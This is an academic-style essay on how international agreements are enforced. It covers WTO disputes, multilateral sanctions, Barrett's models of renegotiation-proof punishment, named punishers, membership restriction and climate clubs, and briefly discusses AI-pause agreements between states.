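Members have filed fewer complaints since the Appellate Body stopped working. UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update (March 2026)* (2026) gives an average of 19 a year for 2010–2019 and 8.5 a year for 2020–2025. Members started 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). Six of the 2025 complaints concerned the Trump administration's tariffs (*2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019*, 2026).

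Six is a small number, given how many countries those tariffs hit. In *The WTO Exists for Times Like These; Why Not Use It?*, Bacchus (2025), a former chairman of the Appellate Body, asked why dozens of other governments had neither joined Brazil's case nor brought their own. He argued that a joint complaint would greatly increase the retaliation that members could lawfully threaten. The reasons that Bown identified explain these governments' silence better than thinly spread harm does, since many of their countries had a great deal of trade at stake. Few of them could retaliate effectively against the United States, and many depended on it in other ways. The United States had also threatened to punish countries that challenged it, and could appeal any ruling it lost to the Appellate Body, which is not sitting.

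Some members have created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which began in 2020. Participants agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, whose decisions are binding. The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) lists 61 participants if the EU and each of its 27 member states are counted, and the United States is not among them. Pelc found that participants had imposed fewer harmful trade measures on one another than on outsiders, and that the difference was growing. However, the arrangement had decided only one case by then, and governments that already got along may have been more willing to join.

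### Sanctions that need several countries

One government is enough to start a trade complaint, but economic sanctions usually need several, since the target can otherwise buy the same goods elsewhere. Countries also have more reason to stay out of sanctions than out of a complaint, because besides saving effort they can take over the business that the others have given up.

Suppose ten countries sell a sanctioned country the same machine for 100 and earn 5 on each sale. If one of them stops selling, the sanctioned country buys from the other nine at about the same price. If nine stop, the last seller might charge 150 and earn 55. Each government that joins the sanctions therefore raises the reward for breaking them. But a small coalition would not do better here, because it would barely affect the sanctioned country.

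In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin used 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 to study when governments get others to join. Cooperation was stronger when the leading country bore substantial costs and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. Governments hesitate to give up trade if they think the leader may soon drop the policy or exempt its own exporters. In 1982, only a year after lifting its own embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union, the United States pressed its European allies to stop supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and they refused.

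An institution lets governments trade concessions on one issue for support on another. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain persuaded the other members of the European Community to ban Argentine imports. Few of them cared much about the islands, but they were also negotiating with Britain over the Community's budget, and Martin argues that the link between the two issues kept most of them in the embargo. Italy and Ireland dropped out after a month.

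Larger coalitions have not always done better, however. Several statistical studies before Daniel Drezner's "Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions" (2000) had found that sanctions succeeded less often when more countries cooperated. Cooperation may not have caused the failures, because a government may look for partners mainly when it wants something the target will be very reluctant to give. Drezner tested this and other explanations and concluded that the main problem was enforcement within the coalition. Governments joined and then backslid, which gave the target a reason to wait. Coalitions backed by an international organisation did not have this disadvantage. This evidence suggests that adding countries can help a coalition that has such backing but can weaken an informal one.

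Even organised coalitions have members that cheat. Bryan Early and Robert Spice pointed out in 2015 that sanctions imposed through international institutions still face a good deal of sanctions-busting, or trade that replaces what the target has lost. Members of the institution may do some of this trade themselves, since voting for sanctions does not reduce the profits from breaking them. Early had previously found that allies of the country imposing sanctions were often among those that stepped in to trade with the target. An ally can expect the sanctioning country to hesitate to punish it.

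The sanctions on Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 are consistent with free-riding on enforcement. In March 2022, 141 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore the invasion, but fewer than 50 imposed sanctions. Russia could veto any action by the Security Council, so no institution could oblige the rest to join. India had bought very little Russian oil before the war, but by 2023 Russia supplied more than a third of its imported crude, at a discount. China's trade with Russia rose to a record of about $240 billion that year.

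Some of the leakage came from inside the coalition. The economists Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov found in 2023 that exports from the EU, Britain and the United States to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had risen sharply after the sanctions began, in a pattern suggesting that some of the goods went on to Russia. European governments had formally kept their promise, but policing their own exporters was harder and brought any one government little benefit.

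The EU's institutions held the coalition together, but they also gave each member a veto. EU sanctions need unanimous approval, and most of those against Russia expire unless all members renew them every six months. Hungary used its veto to win concessions, including an exemption that let it keep importing Russian oil by pipeline. In December 2025 the other governments bypassed the veto on one important measure, freezing the Russian central bank's assets indefinitely under an emergency power that requires only a qualified majority.

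Outside the EU, the United States has done much of the work of punishing those who do not join in sanctions. In December 2023 it threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Banks in Turkey and China soon began to delay or refuse payments from Russian customers, although their governments had imposed no sanctions. This is a real-world example of Axelrod's metanorm, and it worked because the United States controlled access to a financial system that almost every bank needs. But the United States also punished selectively. In August 2025 it put an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, but it did not do the same to China, which was buying more and could do the American economy far more harm in return.

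### Who should have the right to enforce

Stremitzer (2009), in *Erga Omnes Norms and the Enforcement of International Law*, uses a small model to show that giving more states the right to enforce a rule can reduce enforcement, even though this seems a natural remedy when too few states enforce it. Under an ordinary rule of international law, only the injured state may take countermeasures against a violator. But some obligations, such as the ban on genocide, are owed to all states (lawyers call them *erga omnes*), and many argue that any state may respond to a breach of these.

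In the model, one state attacks another while a third looks on. Both the victim and the onlooker gain 50 if anyone retaliates against the attacker. A state that retaliates loses 40, and another 20 in reputation if it had no legal right to act. It must first invest in mobilising, and a larger investment makes success more likely. If only the victim has the right to retaliate, the onlooker would end up 10 worse off by acting, so it stays out. The victim knows this and invests enough to succeed 99% of the time. If both have the right, each hopes the other will retaliate, because it would then gain 50 instead of the 10 it would get by retaliating itself. Each then succeeds only about 20% of the time, and the chance that at least one of them retaliates falls to a little over 35%.

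With ten states, the same calculation gives a chance of about 22%, and it never falls much below 20% however many there are. Most of the drop comes from adding the second potential punisher, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The result also depends on the two states making the same choice without being able to coordinate. The model has another equilibrium, in which everyone expects the victim to act, the onlooker does nothing, and the victim again succeeds 99% of the time. Since a victim is an obvious candidate to go first, the wider right may do less harm in practice than it does in the 35% case. It could do more harm where a breach has no obvious victim, or where the victim is too weak to respond.

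Another remedy is to give legal standing, the right to bring a case, to a body whose job is to bring cases. *The design of enforcement* (Johns 2019) distinguishes agreements by who has standing. Private parties can be left to sue when the benefits of enforcement are concentrated, as when a government seizes a foreign company's property and the company wants compensation. When the benefits are diffuse, as with a cleaner environment, people and governments tend to hope that someone else will sue.

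The difference should be visible in the European Union, where both private parties and the European Commission, its executive body, can take legal action over breaches of EU law. Johns and Pelc report that environmental cases made up about 7.5% of the Commission's lawsuits against member states between 1954 and 2009, but only 1.8% of the lawsuits brought by individuals and firms. This suggests that the Commission took up a kind of case that private parties neglected. Because the percentages are shares of different totals, they do not show how much environmental law would have gone unenforced without the Commission.

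EU member states can also sue each other, though they seldom do. In 2021 the Czech Republic sued Poland over Turów, a Polish coal mine near the border that it said was draining groundwater from Czech villages. The harm was environmental, but it fell largely on one neighbour, which was willing to go to court. When Poland ignored an order to stop mining, the EU's Court of Justice fined it €500,000 a day. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from the EU funds due to Poland, and no other member had to give up any trade to punish it.

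The WTO could not easily copy this. Bown discusses a proposal for an independent WTO prosecutor, who could act for all the countries that a measure harms, so that weaker ones would not have to confront a powerful trading partner. A prosecutor would deal with the delay in filing. But the WTO has no funds to withhold from a government that ignores a ruling, and its members would still have to impose retaliatory tariffs themselves.

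A central prosecutor also needs the goodwill of the governments it prosecutes. R. Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone found that the European Commission opened about two thirds fewer cases against member states in 2018 than in 2004, and referred 87% fewer to the Court of Justice. They argue that the Commission's leaders held back cases because they needed the same governments to support their policy proposals.

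## When a threat to punish is credible

A threat deters a breach only if the member tempted to cheat expects the others to carry it out. They might not, for two reasons. One punisher may do better by abstaining while the rest go ahead, which is second-order free-riding. Or all the punishers may do better by agreeing to cancel the punishment, which involves no free-riding. Game theorists call a threat renegotiation-proof if the punishers would not jointly prefer to cancel it after a breach.

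Permanent retaliation deals with the first problem but not the second. In the earlier example of ten states, acting costs a state 3 and gives every state 1. Suppose all ten stop for good after any breach. A state that then resumed alone would lose 2 in every round, so no single state has a reason to resume. But if all ten resumed, each would get 7 a round instead of nothing. They would therefore want to forgive the violator, and a violator that foresees this has little to fear. In an agreement between just two states, both would have the same reason to forgive, so this particular threat fails in a group of any size.

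The folk theorem requires only that no single player would gain by departing from the plan. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that this is not enough for treaties, because diplomats meet face to face and can reopen an agreement whenever they like. If they could agree to cooperate once, they can do so again after a breach instead of carrying out the punishment. He therefore needed a milder punishment that at least some groups would be willing to carry out, so that he could find out whether group size matters.

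### Barrett's limit

In Barrett's model, each state either cooperates or defects in every round. If z states cooperate, a defector gets bz and a cooperator gets −c + dz. Here c is the cost of cooperating, and each cooperating state adds b to a defector's payoff and d to a cooperator's. Barrett assumes that d is at least as large as b, that no state gains by cooperating alone, and that the total payoff is highest when everyone cooperates. In the ten-state example, b and d are 1 and c is 3.

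The milder punishment is a strategy called "getting even", in which a state cooperates unless another state has defected more often than it has. After a single breach, the violator has to cooperate alone for one round while the others stop, and then everyone resumes. Tit-for-tat is more lenient towards long breaches. If one of two states cheats for 20 rounds and then reforms, the other resumes cooperating immediately afterwards under tit-for-tat, but only after another 20 rounds under getting even.

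With ten states, a violator gets 9 in the round of the breach and loses 2 in the next, for a total of 7, compared with 14 if it had complied. The punishment is therefore easily harsh enough. The violator also has a reason to accept it, since the others will not resume contributing until it does. But the nine punishers have a reason to forgive the violator instead. Each gets only 1 during the punishment, from the violator's lone contribution, and would get 7 if they forgave it.

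In general, a punisher gets b during the punishment and −c + dN if all N states go straight back to cooperating. The punishers will go through with it only if

b ≥ −c + dN

which is the same as

N ≤ (b + c)/d

In the example the limit is four. Four states that forgive a breach get 1 each, which is no more than they get by punishing it, but five would get 2 each.

Barrett gives three examples to show how much the limit on the number of states that can sustain full cooperation varies. If b and d are 3 and c is 4, the limit is two. If b is 2, d is 3 and c is 10, the limit is four, but these values satisfy his other assumptions only when there are six or seven states, so full cooperation cannot be sustained. If b and d are 1 and c is 149, the limit is 150.

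In the last case, the 150 states achieve little by cooperating. Each spends 149 and receives 150, so it gains 1. With the values from the first case, 150 cooperating states would gain 446 each, but they would never give that up for a round to punish one violator. Under the inequality, no member's gain at full cooperation can exceed b, which is what a defector receives when one other state cooperates. Barrett concludes that nearly all the world's states can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small.

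He uses "gains" to mean the improvement over what states would do without an agreement. These gains can be small even when a problem is very serious. He thinks this was true of the ozone layer, because every industrial country had reason to ban the chemicals that damaged it on its own.

### Joining and complying

Barrett's second model separates joining an agreement from complying with it. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that Chayes and Chayes are right and members always keep their promises. States first decide whether to join. The members then choose jointly whether to cooperate, and each outsider decides for itself.

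Suppose there are five states, b and d are 3, and c is 4. Two of them join and cooperate, gaining 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each. A third state would get only 5 by joining, so it stays out. If one of the two members left, the other would stop cooperating and both would get nothing. If all five cooperated, each would get 11, but the agreement ends up with only two members even though nobody breaks a promise.

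The number of members in this model is the smallest whole number above c/d, which is Schelling's k, the smallest group that gains by cooperating on its own. When b equals d, it is also the limit Barrett found for getting even. Perfect compliance therefore adds no cooperation. Barrett explains that the worst thing a member can do to the others is to behave as if it had left. A threat that stops members from leaving will also stop them from cheating, so, in his words, "compliance enforcement comes free of charge". He thinks the hard part is getting states to join and stay.

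A threat to punish depends on states being able to see what the others do. A state that withdraws openly can expect a response, while one that cheats in secret may benefit from the others' restraint for years. Where breaches are easy to hide, as with biological weapons, a government may prefer cheating to leaving, so a threat that deters only withdrawal would not be enough.

In both of Barrett's models, the maximum number of states that can hold an agreement together does not depend on how many states there are. The threat to punish works perfectly up to that number, but above it a member can leave or cheat without being punished.

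Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, dispute the claim that cooperation is lowest where it is most valuable. The claim holds in the linear model, but they give a standard counterexample in which polluting has diminishing private benefits. Depending on how quickly those benefits diminish, the stable number of members ranges from two to nearly everyone, and the gains from cooperation do not consistently fall as that number rises.

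Karp and Sakamoto also show how a large agreement could survive without anyone punishing. In their model, any member can abandon the agreement, which sends all the states back to negotiate a new one. A member that leaves a successful agreement might free-ride on the next, but it might also end up in a small, ineffective one. States would risk leaving if they expected another success almost at once, and they would settle for a mediocre agreement if they had no hope of success. A large agreement therefore lasts only if their expectations fall somewhere in between, and Karp and Sakamoto don't claim that they will.

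### Naming only some members as punishers

Getting even requires every other member to stop cooperating after a breach, which is why forgiveness becomes tempting in a large group. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) divides the members into two regions and leaves the punishment to those in the violator's own region. In the ten-state example, each region can then have four members, so eight states take part instead of four. After a breach, the three punishers each get a payoff of 5, mostly because the other region is still cooperating. They would gain nothing by forgiving, since that would also give them 5.

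*A climate agreement with full participation* (Froyn and Hovi, 2008) shows how an agreement can include everyone. After a breach, a fixed number of members, m, stop cooperating for one round while the violator and all the remaining members cooperate. The punishers then resume cooperating.

With ten states, three punishers are enough. The violator gets 9 in the round of the breach and 4 in the next, a total of 13 instead of the 14 it would have got by complying. During the punishment, seven states are cooperating, so each punisher receives 7 and spends nothing. A punisher would also get 7 by forgiving the violator, so it has no reason to forgive. With a hundred states, three punishers are still enough. The violator gets 193 over the two rounds instead of 194, and each punisher gets 97 whether it punishes or forgives.

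Fujita and Takashima (2016), in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, set out the proof. For very patient states, the number of punishers has to satisfy

(c − b − (d − b)N)/b < m ≤ (c − (d − b)N)/b

If fewer states punished a breach, the violator would gain from it, and if more did, they would rather forgive it. The table applies this formula to the ten-state example and to Barrett's three cases.

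| b | d | c | Most members if everyone punishes | Punishers needed if all states take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3, for any number of states from 4 up |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1, for any number of states from 2 up |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 2 of 6 states, or 1 of 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 149 | 150 | 149, for any number of states from 150 up |

The most striking case is in the second row, where Barrett's limit was two states, but the same agreement could include every state in the world if it had a single named punisher.

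Barrett had considered this kind of punishment in an appendix to his paper and rejected it because of its effect on the bystanders, the members that neither cheated nor punish. In the ten-state example, the punishment reduces what each of the six bystanders gets from 7 to 4, so they would all rather forgive. Barrett requires that no state other than the violator prefer forgiveness, while Froyn and Hovi require only that at least one of those states would not gain from it.

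There is a good argument for the weaker requirement. To forgive the violator, the punishers would have to start bearing the cost of 3 again, and the bystanders cannot make them do it. But the bystanders, who together lose 18 during the punishment, could offer them money. Since the punishers are indifferent, even a small payment would be enough. Barrett shows that his original limit returns if the members can compensate each other this way. Which requirement is right therefore depends on whether governments could arrange such a payment before the punishment ended. They probably couldn't if it lasted a few weeks, but they might if it lasted years.

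The number of punishers also has to be exactly right, because the two ends of the formula are always 1 apart and only one whole number fits between them. Suppose the ten states name three punishers because they believe cooperating costs 3. If it really costs 5, a violator gains 1 by cheating. If it costs 2, the punishers would do better by forgiving, which gets them 8, than by punishing, which gets them 7. Governments know such costs only roughly and have reasons to misstate them.

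In all these models, a state punishes by no longer paying for the public good, which saves it money. Each punisher therefore wants to take part, and the only danger is that they agree to stop punishing. Economic sanctions and military responses hurt the punisher too, so naming a few members to impose them would settle who is responsible but would not make those members willing to act.

### Smaller obligations and unequal states

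A treaty can also keep its members by requiring less of them. Fujita and Takashima describe a later model by Barrett, the "consensus treaty", in which states can carry out part of a measure. All states take part, and after a breach the others cut back somewhat instead of stopping. If b equals d, each state can gain at most b²(N − 1)/c under this treaty.

In the ten-state example, this comes to a gain of 3 for each state, or 30 in total, with each carrying out about 43% of the full measure. If only four states joined but carried out the full measure, the total gain would be 28, including what the six outsiders receive. Full cooperation among all ten would produce 70. The broad, shallow treaty and the narrow, deep one therefore do about equally well here, and both produce less than half of what is possible.

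The same formula shows how much a treaty must be weakened as it adds members. Four states can carry out the whole measure, five can carry out 67% of it, ten 43%, and a hundred 34%. The share never falls below a third, however many states join. Most of the loss comes from the first few members above the limit of four.

*Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) showed that even this dilution is avoidable in theory. With a limited number of punishers, all states can agree to the efficient level of effort if they care enough about the future. How patient they need to be depends partly on how soon punishment follows a breach. Fujita and Takashima point out that the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period lasted five years, and that nobody could establish a breach until two or three years after it ended. With delays like that, a shallow agreement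 might be the only kind that holds.

Most of this work treats states as identical, though real states differ. Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022) modelled climate agreements among unequal countries that anticipate how others will react when they join or leave. They found that either one coalition of all countries or several smaller ones can form, even if countries can renegotiate. If governments are patient, the number of signatories to each agreement is always a Tribonacci number (such as 4, 7, 13 or 24), where each term in the sequence is the sum of the previous three. Real treaties should not be expected to match these exact sizes, but the model shows that the usual prediction of tiny coalitions depends on what a state expects to happen after it leaves.

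That prediction is still the starting point for new work. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* and report that the basic models typically produce coalitions of two or three countries, and never more than four under the most common assumptions about costs and benefits. Unequal countries can form larger coalitions, but mainly by including countries that have a lot to gain from polluting, suffer little from it, and contribute little to the common effort.

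Grabisch and colleagues model a coalition that grows or shrinks by one country at a time until no country wants to join or leave. In their example, charging a country for leaving can produce a larger stable coalition. They justify the charge as compensation for the harm to those who stay. But the charge might deter other states from joining, and no court could force a departing government to pay.

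### Punishments that fall on the violator

Barrett's ceiling exists because members punish a violator by withholding something they all enjoy. If a punishment hurts only the violator, the other members have much less reason to cancel it.

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011) designed such a punishment for climate agreements in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*. A state that falls short has to do more in the next period, and the others may do less, so that the total stays the same. Each state's new obligation is its original target plus a multiple of the difference between its shortfall and the average shortfall.

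Suppose three states each promise to cut emissions by 10 units, and one cuts only 7. Its shortfall is 3, and the average shortfall is 1. If the multiple is 2, the violator owes 14 in the next period, which is 10 plus twice the difference between its shortfall and the average. The others owe 8 each, for the same total of 30. If all three meet these targets, each owes 10 again. If the violator again cuts only 7, it then owes more than 19, and the others owe only about 5 each. By refusing, it loses much of the benefit it was getting from their cuts.

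The two compliant states gain from this punishment because they get the same total cut for less effort. The punished state could not buy them off, because the punishment only moves the burden from one state to another, so cancelling it would create no gain to share. Heitzig and colleagues prove that, for any number of states, no state or group of them can gain by departing from the rule.

The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, added 1.3 times a country's shortfall to its next obligation but did not reduce other countries' obligations. Enforcing that rule would have pushed total emissions cuts above the efficient level, giving every member a reason to relax it. A country that never met its obligations would also have escaped punishment.

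The proof assumes that an extra unit of effort costs every state the same, which would be roughly true with an international market in emission permits, and that every state can see what the others have contributed. It also assumes that a state can do more than the agreement requires. A country can make up for cutting its emissions too little by later cutting them by 14 units instead of 10, but it cannot make up for an illegal nuclear test in the same way, because it cannot carry out fewer than zero tests.

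States could instead put down money in advance. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) studies games that end on a known date, where cooperation normally breaks down because nobody can punish a breach in the last round. In each round, players may pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary, which returns the money at the end unless there has been a breach. In the ten-state example, a state gains 2 by cheating in the last round, so it would comply if it stood to lose a deposit of more than 2. Players can build up the deposit through small payments, which is cheaper for them than paying it all at the start.

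The players do not have to commit themselves, but the intermediary must follow its rule. This makes the loss of a deposit harder to reverse than an ordinary punishment, at least if the players cannot instruct the intermediary to return the money. In the main version of the scheme, however, the players also stop cooperating after a breach, and Salizzoni and colleagues do not test whether the players would jointly prefer to resume cooperation.

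Trade is the most obvious benefit that members can deny to one state at a time, but denying it does not reliably solve the problem. In a laboratory experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that linking trade to a public good can help or hurt, depending on how the gains from the two compare. The link also puts trade cooperation at risk, so players who cannot coordinate on the better outcome may lose both the trade and the public good.

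A threat to punish may also be credible because carrying it out protects the state that made it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building safeguards into AI chips, uses a simple model of states that have agreed to limit AI development. If one state defects, the race resumes, with some risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. The less a state improves its chance of winning the race by defecting first, and the more the agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe, the more stable the agreement is. Resuming the race hurts all sides, as permanent retaliation does, but a state that held back while its rival raced ahead would be even worse off. The states might still agree to stop again, but each would have to decide whether to accept the head start that the defector had gained.

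A response to a breach has to come in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause their most advanced AI work while the available computing power keeps growing. A secret breach would therefore take less and less time to reach the frontier, which shortens the response window, the time in which the other country can still respond. In one of the paper's examples, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Two countries are always few enough to satisfy Barrett's limit, so an agreement can fail for lack of time even with the smallest possible membership.

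### Do people forgive as the theory predicts?

Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, tested Barrett's model in a laboratory experiment that followed its assumptions closely. They looked at two of its odder predictions: that more players will cooperate when cooperating costs more, and that the number who cooperate does not depend on group size. They found very little support for either.

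The result casts doubt on Barrett's formula as a way to predict how many will cooperate, but it does not show that large groups enforce agreements well. Helland and Hovi also list nine restrictive assumptions in the model, including identical countries, immediate punishment at full strength, and perfect information about what everyone did. These simplifications cannot easily explain why the model's predictions failed in their experiment, because the experiment reproduced the model's conditions. The participants probably did not reason about punishment and forgiveness as the theory requires.

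An experiment on price-fixing points to the same conclusion. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) let players send each other messages and found that credible threats, made before play began, did the most to support cooperation. The chance to renegotiate also made cooperation easier, although some theories predict that it would weaken those threats by letting players talk their way out of punishment. Governments may behave more as those theories predict, but the experiment gives a reason to doubt that members will let a violator off merely because they can meet and discuss the violation.

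## What restricting the membership gains and costs

Restricting membership helps only in some circumstances. In Barrett's model, a group of states can enforce full cooperation only up to a certain size, so negotiators might stop inviting states once the group reaches that size. But excluded states can still do what the agreement forbids.

A small membership makes enforcement easier if it includes nearly all the states able to commit the breach the agreement exists to prevent. The members also need some benefit they can withhold from outsiders, or a state will lose little by leaving. Little of the restricted activity should move to non-members, a shift economists call leakage. Each member also needs enough at stake in a breach to be willing to punish it, because in a small group few others might do so instead.

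A group can leave out some capable states and still achieve a lot. France and China stayed out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and together carried out more than sixty nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the last in 1980. Fallout still declined steeply, because the United States and the Soviet Union had produced most of it, and neither had much reason to resume atmospheric tests in response to French or Chinese ones. For the climate, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* similarly recommends negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters. It argues that this would help, whereas splitting the world into several regional coalitions would not solve a global problem.

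Leakage raises the number of states that must join for the members to gain. In the earlier example of ten states, a state gives up 3 by acting and every state gains 1, so four states gain by acting together even if the rest do nothing. Suppose that outsiders take over activity that the members have abandoned, and this undoes a quarter of what the members achieve. Each action is then worth only 0.75 to every state, so four members break even and the agreement needs five for them to gain. If outsiders undo half, it needs seven.

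For carbon emissions, leakage seems to be modest. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 modelling studies in 2014 and found that on average about 14% of the emissions cut by one group of countries would reappear elsewhere. Leakage can be much worse for an embargo on weapons technology, because a buyer that needs one special machine only has to find one seller outside the embargo.

### Starting with the most committed states

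Founders can also leave states out at first and admit them later. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued for this in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), which tries to explain why so many international organisations start small and grow. In their view, an organisation that begins with its most committed states tends to end up demanding more of its members than one that admits every state at once.

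*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) uses eleven states to illustrate a model in which members vote on a single rule that applies to all of them. State 1 wants the strictest limit on pollution and state 11 the loosest. If all eleven vote and a simple majority decides, the limit will be the one that state 6 wants. If only the five strictest states join, it will be the one that state 3 wants.

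Downs and colleagues assumed that decisions require a two-thirds majority, which can protect the founders' limit as others join. Suppose the five founders have adopted state 3's limit and then admit states 6, 7 and 8. Five of the eight members would now like a looser limit, but they need six votes and would have them only once state 9 joined. The founders can therefore admit three less committed states without weakening the limit, and make the others wait until those states' preferences have changed.

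The European Community began in 1957 with six states that were ready to integrate their economies, and later applicants had to adopt its existing rules before they could join. Members therefore have a lot of influence over an applicant, but they lose most of it once the applicant joins. Hungary met the democratic conditions for membership and joined in 2004. When its government later weakened the courts and the press, the other members could not expel it, because the EU treaties contain no procedure for expulsion. They could have suspended its voting rights, but only if all of them agreed, and for years Poland promised to veto suspension.

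Gilligan replies to Downs and colleagues that the trade-off between breadth and depth comes from assuming that every member must follow the same rule. Members of the Montreal Protocol did not all have to emit the same amount, and the Kyoto Protocol set each industrial country its own target. If one state insists on polluting heavily, the treaty can give it a loose limit without loosening anyone else's, and that state has no reason to ask the others to pollute more.

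In one of Gilligan's examples, four committed states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty, and a reluctant state would emit 2. One committed state proposes the terms, and the invited states accept or reject them.

| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty among the four | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing state | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three committed states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
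| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

In this case, the broader treaty also produces deeper cuts. The reluctant state cuts its emissions by only a third, but when it joins, the three committed states other than the proposer cut theirs by almost nine tenths instead of two thirds. The proposer offers each of those three just enough to make signing worthwhile. They benefit from the reluctant state's cuts, so the proposer can ask more of them and they will still sign.

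The reluctant state would do better still if the other four made a treaty without it, but it cannot bring this about by refusing, because Gilligan assumes that nothing takes effect until every invited state accepts. Gilligan acknowledges this as a limitation, since few real treaties have this requirement. The model also assumes that all members, however many there are, punish any breach together by returning to their old emissions for a fixed number of periods. It is therefore an answer to the argument that a large group has to settle for weak rules, but not to the arguments that large groups fail to notice breaches or leave the punishing to others.

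Separate obligations are also harder to write for some subjects. Countries that share a currency have to share an interest rate, and a complete ban on a weapon can hardly allow the most reluctant member to keep a few. Where governments can tailor the terms, they could even negotiate a separate deal with each state. *Multi-Lateralisms*, a paper from the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, describes both options as wasteful, because a single treaty involves more spending on incentives than necessary and separate deals require more negotiation.

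### What happened as real treaties grew

Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, looked for the trade-off within individual organisations over time. They estimated how much more two countries traded when both belonged to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and did the same for its successor, the WTO. Both organisations increased trade most when they had the fewest members. The effect shrank as more countries joined and eventually became too small to distinguish from zero.

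Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making, which let any member hold up new rules and, under the GATT, let a country that lost a dispute block the ruling against it. As new members brought more varied interests, governments found it harder to agree on limits to the newer forms of protection that were replacing tariffs. The decline may also have other causes. The founders had very high tariffs after the Second World War and could start with the easiest cuts, and later members may have differed from them in ways the estimates do not capture. The WTO also began with about a hundred members and stricter rules than the GATT, after the United States and the European Community used their economic power to push the deal through. So a large organisation can deepen cooperation, at least when its strongest members can get around the veto.

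Comparisons between treaties give less support to the idea that broad agreements must be weak. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) point out that depth has several parts, which need not affect participation in the same way. They found that fewer countries join treaties with more specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement provisions do not seem to deter countries from joining. Treaties that offer assistance attract more members, as do those with dispute settlement procedures.

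Deep treaties also tend to contain stronger enforcement provisions. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs reports on 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or referred only to non-binding arbitration, and 10 named specific sanctions or procedures. The correlation between the strength of enforcement and how much members had changed their behaviour was 0.74. Downs calls this measure of depth crude, and it attributes every change after signing to the treaty. If deep agreements tend to have strong provisions and these do not deter states from joining, negotiators have little reason to restrict membership just to get such provisions into the text. The number of members could still affect whether they use the provisions, and Downs accepts that each has less incentive to punish as membership grows.

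### Which states to keep out

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal predicted that governments would restrict membership more where states have stronger incentives to cheat, partly because one unreliable member can force the others to keep suspending their own cooperation to punish it. They also expected more restriction where governments are unsure what an applicant wants. Demanding entry terms then work as a test, since a state that plans to cheat is less likely to accept them. But where the main difficulty is dividing the gains, they expected a larger membership, because more members make more bargains possible.

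Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) then asked other scholars to test these and similar predictions in eight case studies. *Rational Design* reports that three of the studies examined the link between the temptation to cheat and restricted membership, and that all three contradicted it. A polluted river illustrates one reason. If German factories dump chemicals that flow down to the Netherlands, an agreement that leaves Germany out cannot clean the water. Organisations also rarely expel members, so members have little reason to fear expulsion.

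The other predictions had more support. A study of NATO's expansion found that entry conditions helped the alliance identify reliable partners, though its choice of members also affected how far other countries trusted it. A study of treaties on prisoners of war supported the prediction about dividing gains, but for a different reason. By joining, states showed that they accepted a common standard. Each result rests on only two or three studies, so the statistical evidence is not strong. The river example, however, applies to any agreement where the state most likely to violate it is also the one the others would most like to leave out.

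### Making outsiders pay

A state that gets the benefits of an agreement without joining has no reason to join. Members can give it a reason by adding a benefit they can withhold from non-members, which turns the agreement into a club. In "Climate Clubs" (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that members each apply an agreed minimum carbon price at home and put a small uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club.

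Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions that were free to join or leave. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions barely reduced emissions. With a minimum price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $50, this required a tariff of about 5%. At $100, few regions joined even with a 10% tariff.

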